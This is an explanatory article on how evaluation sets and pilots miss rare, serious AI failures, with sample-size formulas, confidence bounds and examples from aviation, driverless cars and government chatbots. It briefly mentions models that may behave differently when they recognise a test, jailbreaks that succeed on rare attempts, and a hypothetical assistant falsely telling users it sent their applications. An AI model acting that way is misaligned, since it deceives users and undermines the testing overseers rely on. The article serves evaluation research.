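# Why AI tests and pilots miss rare, serious failures, and how large a test must be to find them

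## What it means for a test to miss a failure

Before releasing an AI system to everyone, organisations usually test it on an evaluation set, which is a fixed collection of prompts with some means of judging the answers. They may then run a pilot, a time-limited trial with real users. Both methods produce a sample of the system's behaviour, from which organisations have to infer how it will behave over a far larger number of uses. This inference works well for common faults but badly for faults that turn up once in thousands of uses, and a few of these rare faults do serious harm.

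Suppose a benefits office tries out an AI assistant on its helpline. Over eight weeks, 200 claimants have 5,000 conversations with it. Nothing goes badly wrong, so the office opens the assistant to the public, and it now handles a million conversations a month. In one conversation in 10,000, the assistant tells someone who qualifies for a benefit not to apply, and the person follows the advice and misses the deadline. After release, this will happen to about 100 people a month.

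The pilot would probably have given no warning. Each conversation has a 0.9999 chance of passing without this failure. If the conversations are independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in another, the chance that all 5,000 pass without it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times:

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

So there is a 61% chance that the pilot contains no such failure, a 30% chance that it contains exactly one, and a 9% chance that it contains more. A clean pilot is the most likely result even if nobody at the office makes a mistake. If the assistant gave the bad advice once in 1,000 conversations, fewer than 1% of such pilots would be clean. If it did so once in 100,000, about 95% would be clean, and there would still be ten cases a month after release.

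### The terms

A failure is an output or action that the system should not have produced. Some of the helpline assistant's failures are small, such as giving last year's opening hours. Severity is the amount of harm a failure does when it happens, regardless of how often it happens. A failure is severe if it does enough harm that a single case matters, such as a missed benefit deadline.

The failure rate, written p, is the probability that one real use ends in a specific kind of failure. The assistant therefore has one rate for giving wrong opening hours and another for turning away eligible claimants. If an office adds the two together, it no longer knows the second rate, which is the one it most needs.

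"Real use" here means the operating distribution, which is the mix of inputs, users and circumstances that the system meets after release. This mix is often wider than test writers have in mind. For instance, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users on ChatGPT's individual plans now mainly use a language other than English. An English-only evaluation set would leave out the main language of most of these users. A representative sample is a set of test cases in which each kind of case appears about as often as it does in real use. The 61% above applies only if the pilot was a representative sample.

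Detection probability and confidence are easy to confuse. Detection probability is the chance that a test of a given size shows the failure at least once, if the failure occurs at a stated rate. For the helpline pilot and a rate of one in 10,000, it is 39%. Confidence applies when reasoning in the opposite direction, from a result to the failure rates that could have produced it. An analyst who has seen 5,000 conversations without a failure can calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the result does not rule out. At 95% confidence, the method gives a bound below the true rate at most one time in 20. The bound here is about 3 in 5,000, using a shortcut called the rule of three. At a million conversations a month, the pilot therefore leaves open the possibility of about 600 missed deadlines a month, although it gives no reason to think that the number is that high.

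### How far use outruns testing

The helpline assistant holds 200 times as many conversations in its first month of release as it held in the whole pilot. The ratio is much larger for the big general-purpose models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day in use (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A set of 1,000 representative prompts, each answered once, has about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

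Anthropic, where most of that paper's authors work, gives an example in its plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Testers might try one jailbreaking technique thousands of times, see it fail every time and dismiss it, but it might still work at least once in a million attempts by the public. When a single success would be catastrophic, the chance of at least one success across all uses matters more than the average rate, and that chance rises with every use.

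Providers' own figures support the "billions", though the 2026 total has to be estimated. In mid-2025, users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a direct count reported in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, and that these alone average billions a week. If "billions" means at least two billion and the share is between 5% and 10%, users send at least 20 billion messages a week in total, or roughly 3 billion a day. This estimate relies on a rounded figure from January, when OpenAI reported more than 800 million regular users. By late September the company claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so the present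 volume is probably higher.

At 3 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages would happen 300,000 times a day. One that occurs once in 100 million would still happen 30 times a day, and an evaluation set of a few thousand representative prompts would almost certainly miss it.

### Four ways a failure escapes

A test can find no failures because it is too small or because it doesn't match how the model is used, two reasons that Jones and colleagues distinguish. The result can also depend on the answer the model gives on the day and on what happens to that answer afterwards.

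**Too few tests.** Jones and colleagues isolate this case by assuming that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The evaluation flags a risk if any output shows the unwanted behaviour. Even then, it can miss behaviour that later appears in deployment, because deployment involves so many more queries. The helpline's 61% is a miss of this kind. The office can run more tests or, as Jones and colleagues do, try to forecast the rare failures from near misses.

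A test of any size will miss a failure if it includes none of the cases that trigger it. Suppose the bad advice comes up only when a claimant has just separated from a partner and the two still share a tenancy, and such claimants account for one conversation in 100 after release. If the pilot's volunteers include none of them, the office could extend the pilot to 50,000 conversations and still not see the failure. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test (an early release to a limited group of real users) can partly correct the mismatch between the test and real use, but cannot account for changes over time. For example, a pilot that ends in June will include few people who are worried about a January deadline.

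The circumstances of a test can also differ from those of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, criticise most safety evaluations for covering too little, not representing real use, and generally being recognisable as tests. A model that can detect the signs of a test may answer differently than it would to a real claimant's message, which lacks those signs.

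A test can include the right prompt and still miss a failure, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that a model's answer to a given prompt is a failure. Jones and colleagues, who call it the elicitation probability, found many queries for which it was above zero but below 1%. Some of these were jailbreaks that looked useless because the model refused on most attempts, but it produced usable instructions on a few.

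Suppose the office's testers do think of the separated couple with the shared tenancy, and the assistant gets this case wrong one time in 100. They run it once, it passes, and they move on. After release, 10,000 claimants a month bring the same problem, and 100 of them get the wrong answer. The case comes up in one conversation in 100 and fails one time in 100, which gives the overall failure rate of one in 10,000. If the testers had run that one prompt 300 times, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Repeating prompts would not have helped if they had never thought of the case.

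**A failure can occur during a test without being recorded in the results.** Every test relies on a grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A claimant who is wrongly told by the assistant that she does not qualify may well give it five stars, and the harm comes to light months later, if at all. If staff read one transcript in 20, picked at random, a single bad conversation has a 95% chance of going unread. Automated graders read every transcript, but often judge them crudely. In part of their work on chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful to a wrongdoer if a particular keyword appeared anywhere in it. That shortcut is sensible for checking a forecasting method, but a safety check that used it would miss an answer that gave the same help in other words.

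Even when the grader catches a serious failure, the summary may not show how serious it was. One failed conversation in 5,000 leaves a success rate of 99.98%, whether the failure was ruinous or only a wrong opening time.

These causes compound. At the assumed rate, the pilot contains an average of 0.5 severe failures, so if its size is its only flaw, the chance of a clean report is 61%. If graders catch only half of the severe failures, the average number caught falls to 0.25 and the chance of a clean report rises to 78%. If the pilot also includes failure-prone cases half as often as real use does, the chance rises to 88%.

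### Rare failures and unforeseen kinds of failure

So far the office has known which failure it was looking for. Graders could check transcripts against a written description, "tells an eligible claimant not to apply", and the only difficulty was that the failure seldom happened. Graders have no such description for a kind of failure nobody foresaw, and that failure need not be rare.

The assistant might sometimes tell people that it has sent their application when it cannot send anything. Its advice on eligibility in these conversations is correct, so a reviewer with an eligibility checklist passes them. This could happen in one conversation in 200, or about 25 times during the pilot, without anyone recording it. A pilot four times as long would produce about 100 unrecorded cases. The office needs someone to read transcripts without a checklist, or to ask claimants afterwards what happened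 to their applications.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes novel failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI observed them after giving some of its own staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence was part of the problem, since a model that works at a task for longer has more opportunities to take an action nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The failures came to light because people were using the model for real work and OpenAI was watching what it did. Running more of the old evaluations would have been a poor substitute, because they had not been built around failures of this kind.

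This distinction limits any sample-size calculation, which bounds only the rate of whatever the grader counts under a given definition of failure. The helpline's figure of 600 a month is a bound on claimants whom the assistant wrongly turns away, and does not cover the applications that were never sent.

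## How many tests it takes to see or rule out a rare failure

The helpline pilot's 61% chance of a clean result comes from a formula that works for any failure rate p and any number of independent tests n. The chance that all n tests pass is

(1 − p)^n

The detection probability is the remainder, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

To plan a test, the office can run the formula backwards. It decides how large a chance of missing the failure it will accept, say 5%, and solves for n:

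(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of one in 10,000, the formula gives 29,956 conversations. At 625 conversations a week, the pilot would take 48 weeks to collect that many, while the public helpline handles that many in a day.

The number of tests needed for a detection probability of 80%, 95% or 99% is:

| Failure rate | 80% | 95% | 99% |
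|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 160,943 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 1,609,438 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The same numbers can be used to interpret a finished test. If 29,956 conversations pass without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but testing for a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many. These figures assume independent, representative tests and a grader who catches every failure. More tests are needed if conversations are correlated or the grader misses some failures.

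### The rule of three

The shortcut for the upper bound follows from the formula because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. So n is about 3/p, and after n clean tests the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. For the helpline pilot, the exact bound is 5.99 in 10,000 and the shortcut gives 6. The gap is wider with only 20 tests, where the exact bound is 13.9% and the shortcut gives 15%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

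A bound means little without its confidence level. The "three" applies at 95% confidence and becomes 1.6 at 80% and 4.6 at 99%, so the same clean pilot can rule out only more than about 320 missed deadlines a month at 80% confidence, 600 at 95% or 920 at 99%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed the rule of three in a 1983 medical article on "zero numerators", results in which the event of interest has not yet happened. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's rate. The result is weak evidence that the new agent is any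 safer, because there would also be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients given the old one.

### Error bars that shrink to nothing

Many analysts would reach for a different formula, the normal interval found in introductory statistics courses. If p̂ is the share of tests that failed, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

When no test has failed, p̂ is zero, so the square root is also zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. That interval implies certainty that the failure never happens, whether n is 5 or 5,000. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on clinical studies, notes that the common approximate methods cannot handle a study with no adverse events, and that such studies often give no interval.

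The formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, is also common in AI evaluation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show it producing an interval of zero width on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. They also simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

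Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal interval adequate once a benchmark has thousands of examples. That holds for ordinary accuracy scores, but their simulation drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so few were near zero. If the helpline's true failure rate is one in 10,000, 61% of 5,000-conversation pilots will contain no failures and give an interval from zero to zero, which excludes the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 39% of the time. The formula is reliable only when the test records a reasonable number of failures, which a large sample doesn't guarantee.

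The exact binomial bound, which statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound, avoids the problem. After k failures in n tests, it is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would turn up only 5% of the time. In symbols, it is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) counts the ways to pick which i of the n tests fail. With no failures, only the first term survives, and the equation is the one behind the table above:

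(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the pilot had contained one severe failure, the best single estimate would be one in 5,000, or 200 missed deadlines a month, with an exact upper bound of about 950 a month. With two failures, the upper bound would be about 1,260.

Analysts can get a two-sided interval without meaning to, because many statistical packages return one by default. It leaves 2.5% beyond each end instead of 5% beyond the upper one. The code in Bowyer and colleagues' paper does this, and for the clean pilot it would give an upper limit of about 740 a month, compared with 600 from the one-sided bound. Both limits are correct, and they differ because they leave different probabilities above them.

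Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, which is a reasonable preference for benchmark scores. But when a safety test of n trials finds no failures, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, and a system whose true failure rate is slightly above that bound would still pass the test more than 5% of the time. An office that wants to keep that chance at or below 5% should use the exact bound.

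### Seeing, counting, measuring and comparing

The 29,956 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An office may want a higher chance, and the simplest way to work out how many conversations it needs is to use the expected number of failures, np, where n is the number of conversations and p is the chance of failure in each. When failures are rare, the chance of seeing none is very nearly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3.0. A test therefore has to be big enough to contain three failures on average before the office can be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

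A single failure is weak evidence, because the grader may have misread the transcript, and even if the failure is genuine, it is hard to tell from one example what triggers it. For a 95% chance of seeing at least two failures, the expected number must be 4.7, which takes about 47,000 conversations at a rate of one in 10,000. For the same chance of seeing at least ten, enough for staff to start looking for a common cause, the expected number must be 15.7, which takes about 157,000 conversations. In general, for a 95% chance of at least m failures, the expected number must be high enough that the chance of m − 1 or fewer drops to 5%. The exact bound uses the same calculation, so one failure in 5,000 tests gives an upper bound of 4.7/5,000 on the failure rate.

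Measuring the rate costs far more than seeing the failure. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by p gives the relative standard error r, the typical size of the error as a share of the rate itself. For small p this rearranges to

n ≈ 1/(p × r²)

For r = 10% at a rate of one in 10,000, the office needs a million conversations, which is a month of public traffic. A test of that size contains about 100 failures, and its 95% interval runs roughly 20% either side of the estimate. Settling for r = 50% takes only 40,000 conversations, with four expected failures, but the estimate could then easily be out by a factor of two. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, work through the harder case of 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that rate to within 10% takes 10 million runs of the model.

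The office would also need a large test to compare two versions of the assistant. Suppose one gives the bad advice once in 10,000 conversations and the other twice in 10,000. Running 5,000 conversations on each would be close to useless for telling which is better. The better version would produce 0.5 failures on average and the worse one 1.0, and in more than half of such trials the worse version would show no more failures than the better one.

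To find an adequate size, let p₁ and p₂ be the two failure rates and n the number of tests on each version. For rare failures, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about √((p₁ + p₂)/n). The usual two-sided 5% test declares a difference only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so that two equally good versions set off a false alarm one time in 20. Power is the chance that the test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

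n ≈ 2.80² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For one and two failures in 10,000, this is about 235,000 conversations for each version.

The same problem arises with maths questions. Kim and colleagues compared two small models on variants of a single question, taking the majority answer from 16 attempts at each variant. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed on 0.0254% of the variants and the other on 0.0614%. By the formula above, detecting that difference with plain random sampling would take about 53,000 tests per model.

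The office can use fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones, at least in offline testing, where no claimant has to be assigned to one version. Prompts that both versions handle correctly, or that both get wrong, then drop out of the comparison. In the best case, where the new version fixes half of the old version's failures and adds no new ones, about 79,000 shared prompts are enough. If the two versions fail on entirely different prompts, sharing prompts does almost nothing to reduce the number needed.

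For a failure rate of one in 10,000, the aims compare as follows:

| Aim | Expected failures | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one failure (95% chance) | 3.0 | 30,000 |
| See at least two (95%) | 4.7 | 47,000 |
| See at least ten (95%) | 15.7 | 157,000 |
| Measure the rate, with a relative standard error of 10% | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Tell it from a rate of 2 in 10,000 (80% power) | 24 and 47 | 235,000 per version |

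### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem long before language models existed, and with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a control system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. They started from the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^n, and counted each input to the software as one trial.

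Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten. A single failure would still give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its failure rate per input fell from 98% to below 0.1%. Extending that trend, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the flight standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that returns diminish because testing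 first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause one. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair also weakens the earlier evidence because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that confidence in a repaired program has to come from a long failure-free run after the repair. If the benefits office rewrites the assistant's instructions at the end of week six, only the last 1,250 conversations of the pilot come from the version the public will get. On their own, those conversations are consistent with up to about 2,400 missed deadlines a month, instead of 600.

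Multiplying the failure rates of two models gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice once in 100 conversations, and a second model that checks its answers overlooks one bad answer in 100. Multiplying gives an estimate of one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations, without a test large enough to measure that rate directly. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to the inputs, because a case that is hard for one program is often hard for the next. An office that wants to know the combined failure rate has to test the two models together, with the full number of tests in the table.

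Chat assistants can be tested faster than flight software. Butler and Finelli note that the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs rather than the hours of operation, so a system that receives one input a month could meet the same flight standard after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A developer can likewise run 30,000 written prompts through a model in parallel and have the answers the same day. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for software generally. The main doubts then concern the test set-up and the "oracle", their term for whatever decides if an output is correct. A person who spent two minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours to check all 30,000.

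Driverless cars cannot use parallel computing in the same way if the evidence has to come from real roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

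The rule of three explains the lower end of that range. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. If one death occurs, it would need about 474 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with the same power as in the comparison of the two assistants, takes more than ten billion miles. In 2016, Paddock put the most autonomous miles logged by any developer at about 1.3 million, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec. Even if no one had died in those miles, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would have been about 230 times the human rate. Robotaxi fleets have driven much further since then, but a record without deaths must reach the same 300 million miles to show by itself that a fleet is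 no worse than human drivers.

### What earlier knowledge adds

Calculations like RAND's assume that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objects to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the System Safety mailing list. The post argues that nobody would build such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so there is always some reason for confidence before the test driving begins, and the useful question is how much the driving adds to it.

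Bayesian statistics provides a way to calculate this. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior is uniform, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After n clean tests, the plausibility of a rate p is then proportional to (1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of N further clean tests over all possible rates gives

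chance of N more clean tests = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

If a pilot of n conversations has no failures, the chance that the next N will also have none is almost exactly one half when N equals n. After a clean pilot of 5,000 conversations, for example, the next 5,000 have an even chance of being clean. For the first month of public use, with a million conversations, the chance is about 0.5%.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same result for running time. Under their prior, which is meant to assume no knowledge of the failure rate, a program that has run for a given time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, a tester must first observe a billion failure-free hours. They admit that this prior is unrealistic. The uniform prior is also odd, because under it a helpline that fails most claimants is no less likely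 than one that fails hardly any.

It is also hard to choose a prior that represents knowing nothing. Winkler and colleagues tried several standard priors that statisticians consider uninformative, and found that they give very different results when the count is zero. For the contrast agent, the 95% upper limit ranged from 1.8% down to values arbitrarily close to zero. For the helpline, the uniform prior reproduces the 600 missed deadlines a month, while the equally reasonable Jeffreys prior gives about 380 and raises the chance of a second clean pilot from 50% to 71%.

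They propose using a prior that reflects real knowledge. Suppose a doctor expects the new contrast agent to cause reactions at about the old agent's rate, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the true rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, this doctor's upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

That is a large gain from a small study, and most of it comes from the prior. The doctor's average estimate also falls, from 0.15% to 0.022%. The old agent would have produced a clean run like this 78% of the time, but the run still cuts the estimate to about a seventh because the curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to the doctor's beliefs puts most of its weight on rates very close to zero. A doctor with the same average estimate but more confidence in it would barely have changed their mind, so readers of the final figure need to see the prior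 as well.

Winkler and colleagues also dispute that an upper bound is always the cautious choice. An experimental screening programme for genetic disorders had produced about 13,000 correct negatives when it returned its first positive, for the newborn daughter of one of the three researchers. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate would put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%, while using the average rate from a prior based on expert advice put it at about 5%. The bound overstated the false-positive rate and so made the disorder look less likely. The benefits office can use its bound of 600 to consider how bad things might be, but should not use it in later calculations as the expected number of cases.

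Littlewood and Strigini also use Bayesian methods, but are much less hopeful about what priors can achieve. They consider an engineer who wants to show that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. They work out which prior would justify that conclusion if the system passes the test without failing. In one example, the engineer must have put the chance at 46% before testing, and the test raises it to 50%. In another, the engineer must have started at 49.9%. A strong conclusion from a short test therefore rests mostly on the prior belief, which Littlewood and Strigini insist needs a scientific foundation.

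A good track record can support confidence in a new system, but less than developers might hope. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, a uniform prior gives the next one an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh system still has about an 8% chance of falling short. This calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini noted that expensive expert safety analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

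As a simple prior for the helpline, suppose the office thinks the assistant is equally likely to have the bad-advice fault, at a rate of one in 10,000 conversations, or not to have it at all. The pilot is certain to be clean if the fault is absent and has a 61% chance of being clean if it is present, so a clean pilot raises the probability that the fault is absent from 50% to 62%. If offline tests had already justified 90%, a clean pilot would raise that to 94%. Starting from 50%, the office would need about 30,000 clean conversations to reach 95%. These figures assume one known fault at one rate, and the pilot would be more likely to miss a rarer version of that fault.

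Some safety engineers reject this kind of calculation altogether. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, practitioners whom they respect think that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to design faults, and that trying to do so invites self-deception. Others accept that tests cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and use this to defend civil aviation's existing practice of certifying software by how its developers built and checked it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the doubt exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a calculation is useful if it reveals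 weak grounds for confidence.

They also deny having set a universal limit, although later writers often say they set one at about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can collect. An office that can grade 30,000 representative conversations can test for bad advice that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. To test for bad advice that occurs once in a million, it would need to grade three million, which is three months of public traffic.

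## Why samples of typical cases leave out the inputs and users that fail

The sample sizes above assume representative tests. Even in a perfectly representative sample, a group that makes up 0.1% of use gets only 0.1% of the tests. Most pilots are less representative. They draw on volunteers and trained staff, who are easy to recruit, and often leave out people in crisis, people who write in another language and people who want to break the system.

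### How much a small group adds

An overall failure rate is an average over every kind of case. If each group has a share w of use and its own failure rate r, the overall rate is

p = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A group therefore adds only w × r to the total failure rate. If the assistant failed every time for a group that makes up 0.1% of conversations, and never for anyone else, its overall success rate would still be 99.9%.

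The helpline's rate of one in 10,000 could come from groups of very different sizes:

| Group's share of conversations | Failure rate within the group | Expected conversations in the pilot | Tests of that group for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 5 | 29 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every time | 0.5 | 1 |

In all three cases, a representative pilot of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of missing the failure. If the office knew which claimants to look at, it could find the failure with 299 tests, 29 tests or one test, depending on the case. Otherwise it needs 29,956 conversations from ordinary traffic, nearly all with people who were never at risk.

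A pilot with no failures is also weak evidence about the group. Suppose the pilot includes five claimants from a group that accounts for one conversation in 1,000, and all five get good advice. The 95% upper bound on that group's failure rate is still 45%. The office could truthfully report an upper bound of six failures in 10,000 conversations overall, even if nearly half the people in this group were getting bad advice.

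### Counting people instead of conversations

Some failures depend on who is asking. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice to anyone whose partner lives abroad, which describes one claimant in 1,000. The chance that a representative pilot of 200 users includes none of them is

(1 − 1/1,000)^200 ≈ 0.82

The chance of missing the group depends on the number of users, not on how many conversations each one holds. If each of the 200 users had held 250 conversations instead of 25, the chance would still have been 82%. If 5,000 different people had held one conversation each, it would have been 0.7%. The office would need 2,995 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the group.

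A pilot of this size will either miss the group or overrepresent it, because even one member would supply about 0.5% of the pilot's conversations, five times the group's real share.

People in acute distress are a real example of a group this small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If the helpline's users resembled ChatGPT's, a 200-user pilot would include, on average, 0.14 people in the first category and 0.30 in the second in a given week. The chance of having none that week would be 87% for the first category and 74% for the second. Some people fall into both categories, so the two averages can't be added to get a total.

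Over eight weeks, the expected number stays at 0.30 if the same people are suicidal every week. It rises to 2.4, and the chance of having none falls to 9%, if different people are affected each week and all 200 users remain active. OpenAI gives only weekly shares, so the expected number could be anywhere between the two. Even at 2.4, the office would have only two or three people from which to judge how the assistant treats suicidal claimants.

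OpenAI warns that these estimates may change substantially, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful also flags some conversations wrongly. If 0.07% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the others would raise more false alarms than true ones. But even if the estimates were several times too high, the number of people would still be large, since 0.15% of the 800 million regular users that OpenAI reported in January 2026 is 1.2 million.

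An evaluation set of randomly chosen messages would do no better than the pilot. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

### Who joins a pilot

The calculations so far treat the 200 users as a random draw from everyone who will later use the helpline, but real pilots rarely recruit that way. The office might invite claimants who already use its website, ask some of its own advisers to try the assistant, and run the pilot only during office hours. The advisers would know the official names of benefits and ask clear questions, and the pilot would miss anyone who writes in at two in the morning after getting an eviction notice.

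Britain's government has piloted a similar assistant, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. Its developers widened access in steps. The first test, in late 2023, involved hundreds of invited users, according to Government Digital Service (2024), which was then looking for people who use GOV.UK to run a business. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two later public pilots. In the first, 10,136 recruited users asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unreleased apps, so nobody took part on an Android phone.

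Both pilots were far larger than the helpline's, which made them more likely to include rare users. If both had been random samples of future users, the web pilot would have included about ten people from a group that makes up one in 1,000 users, while the app pilot would have had a 53% chance of including none. The number of answers people check also matters. Staff reviewed and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot, and about one of those would be expected to come from a group that asks one in 1,000 questions.

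Pilots can include people who try to break the system. The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots, roughly one for every 52 questions, and reports that its safeguards stopped them all. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about one in 170 for attempts of the same kind. It gives less assurance about a determined attacker who learns from each refusal. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, acknowledges in the official record it published in October 2025 that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. In May 2026, the Government Digital Service (2026) announced the assistant's launch in the GOV.UK app.

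Sometimes organisers exclude the highest-risk users on purpose. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial in 2023 of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot. The trial excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. Participants also had to own a smartphone and read and write English. They were less worried about AI than the public, with about 20% expressing concern compared with 52% in a national poll.

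The researchers reviewed all 2,207 responses that the generative version produced for its 81 users and found none that broke their predefined safety rules. If the responses were independent, the upper bound would be about 1.4 violations per 1,000 responses, but only for users like these. A separate filter kept any message it classified as potentially concerning from reaching the language model. The review is therefore a fair test of a product that keeps the filter, but it provides little evidence about how the model itself would answer such messages.

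The researchers judged four responses undesirable but within the rules. Three of them came from a single session, in which the user typed in Spanish and the chatbot replied in Spanish. The replies were harmless, but the entry criteria had made this kind of input unlikely.

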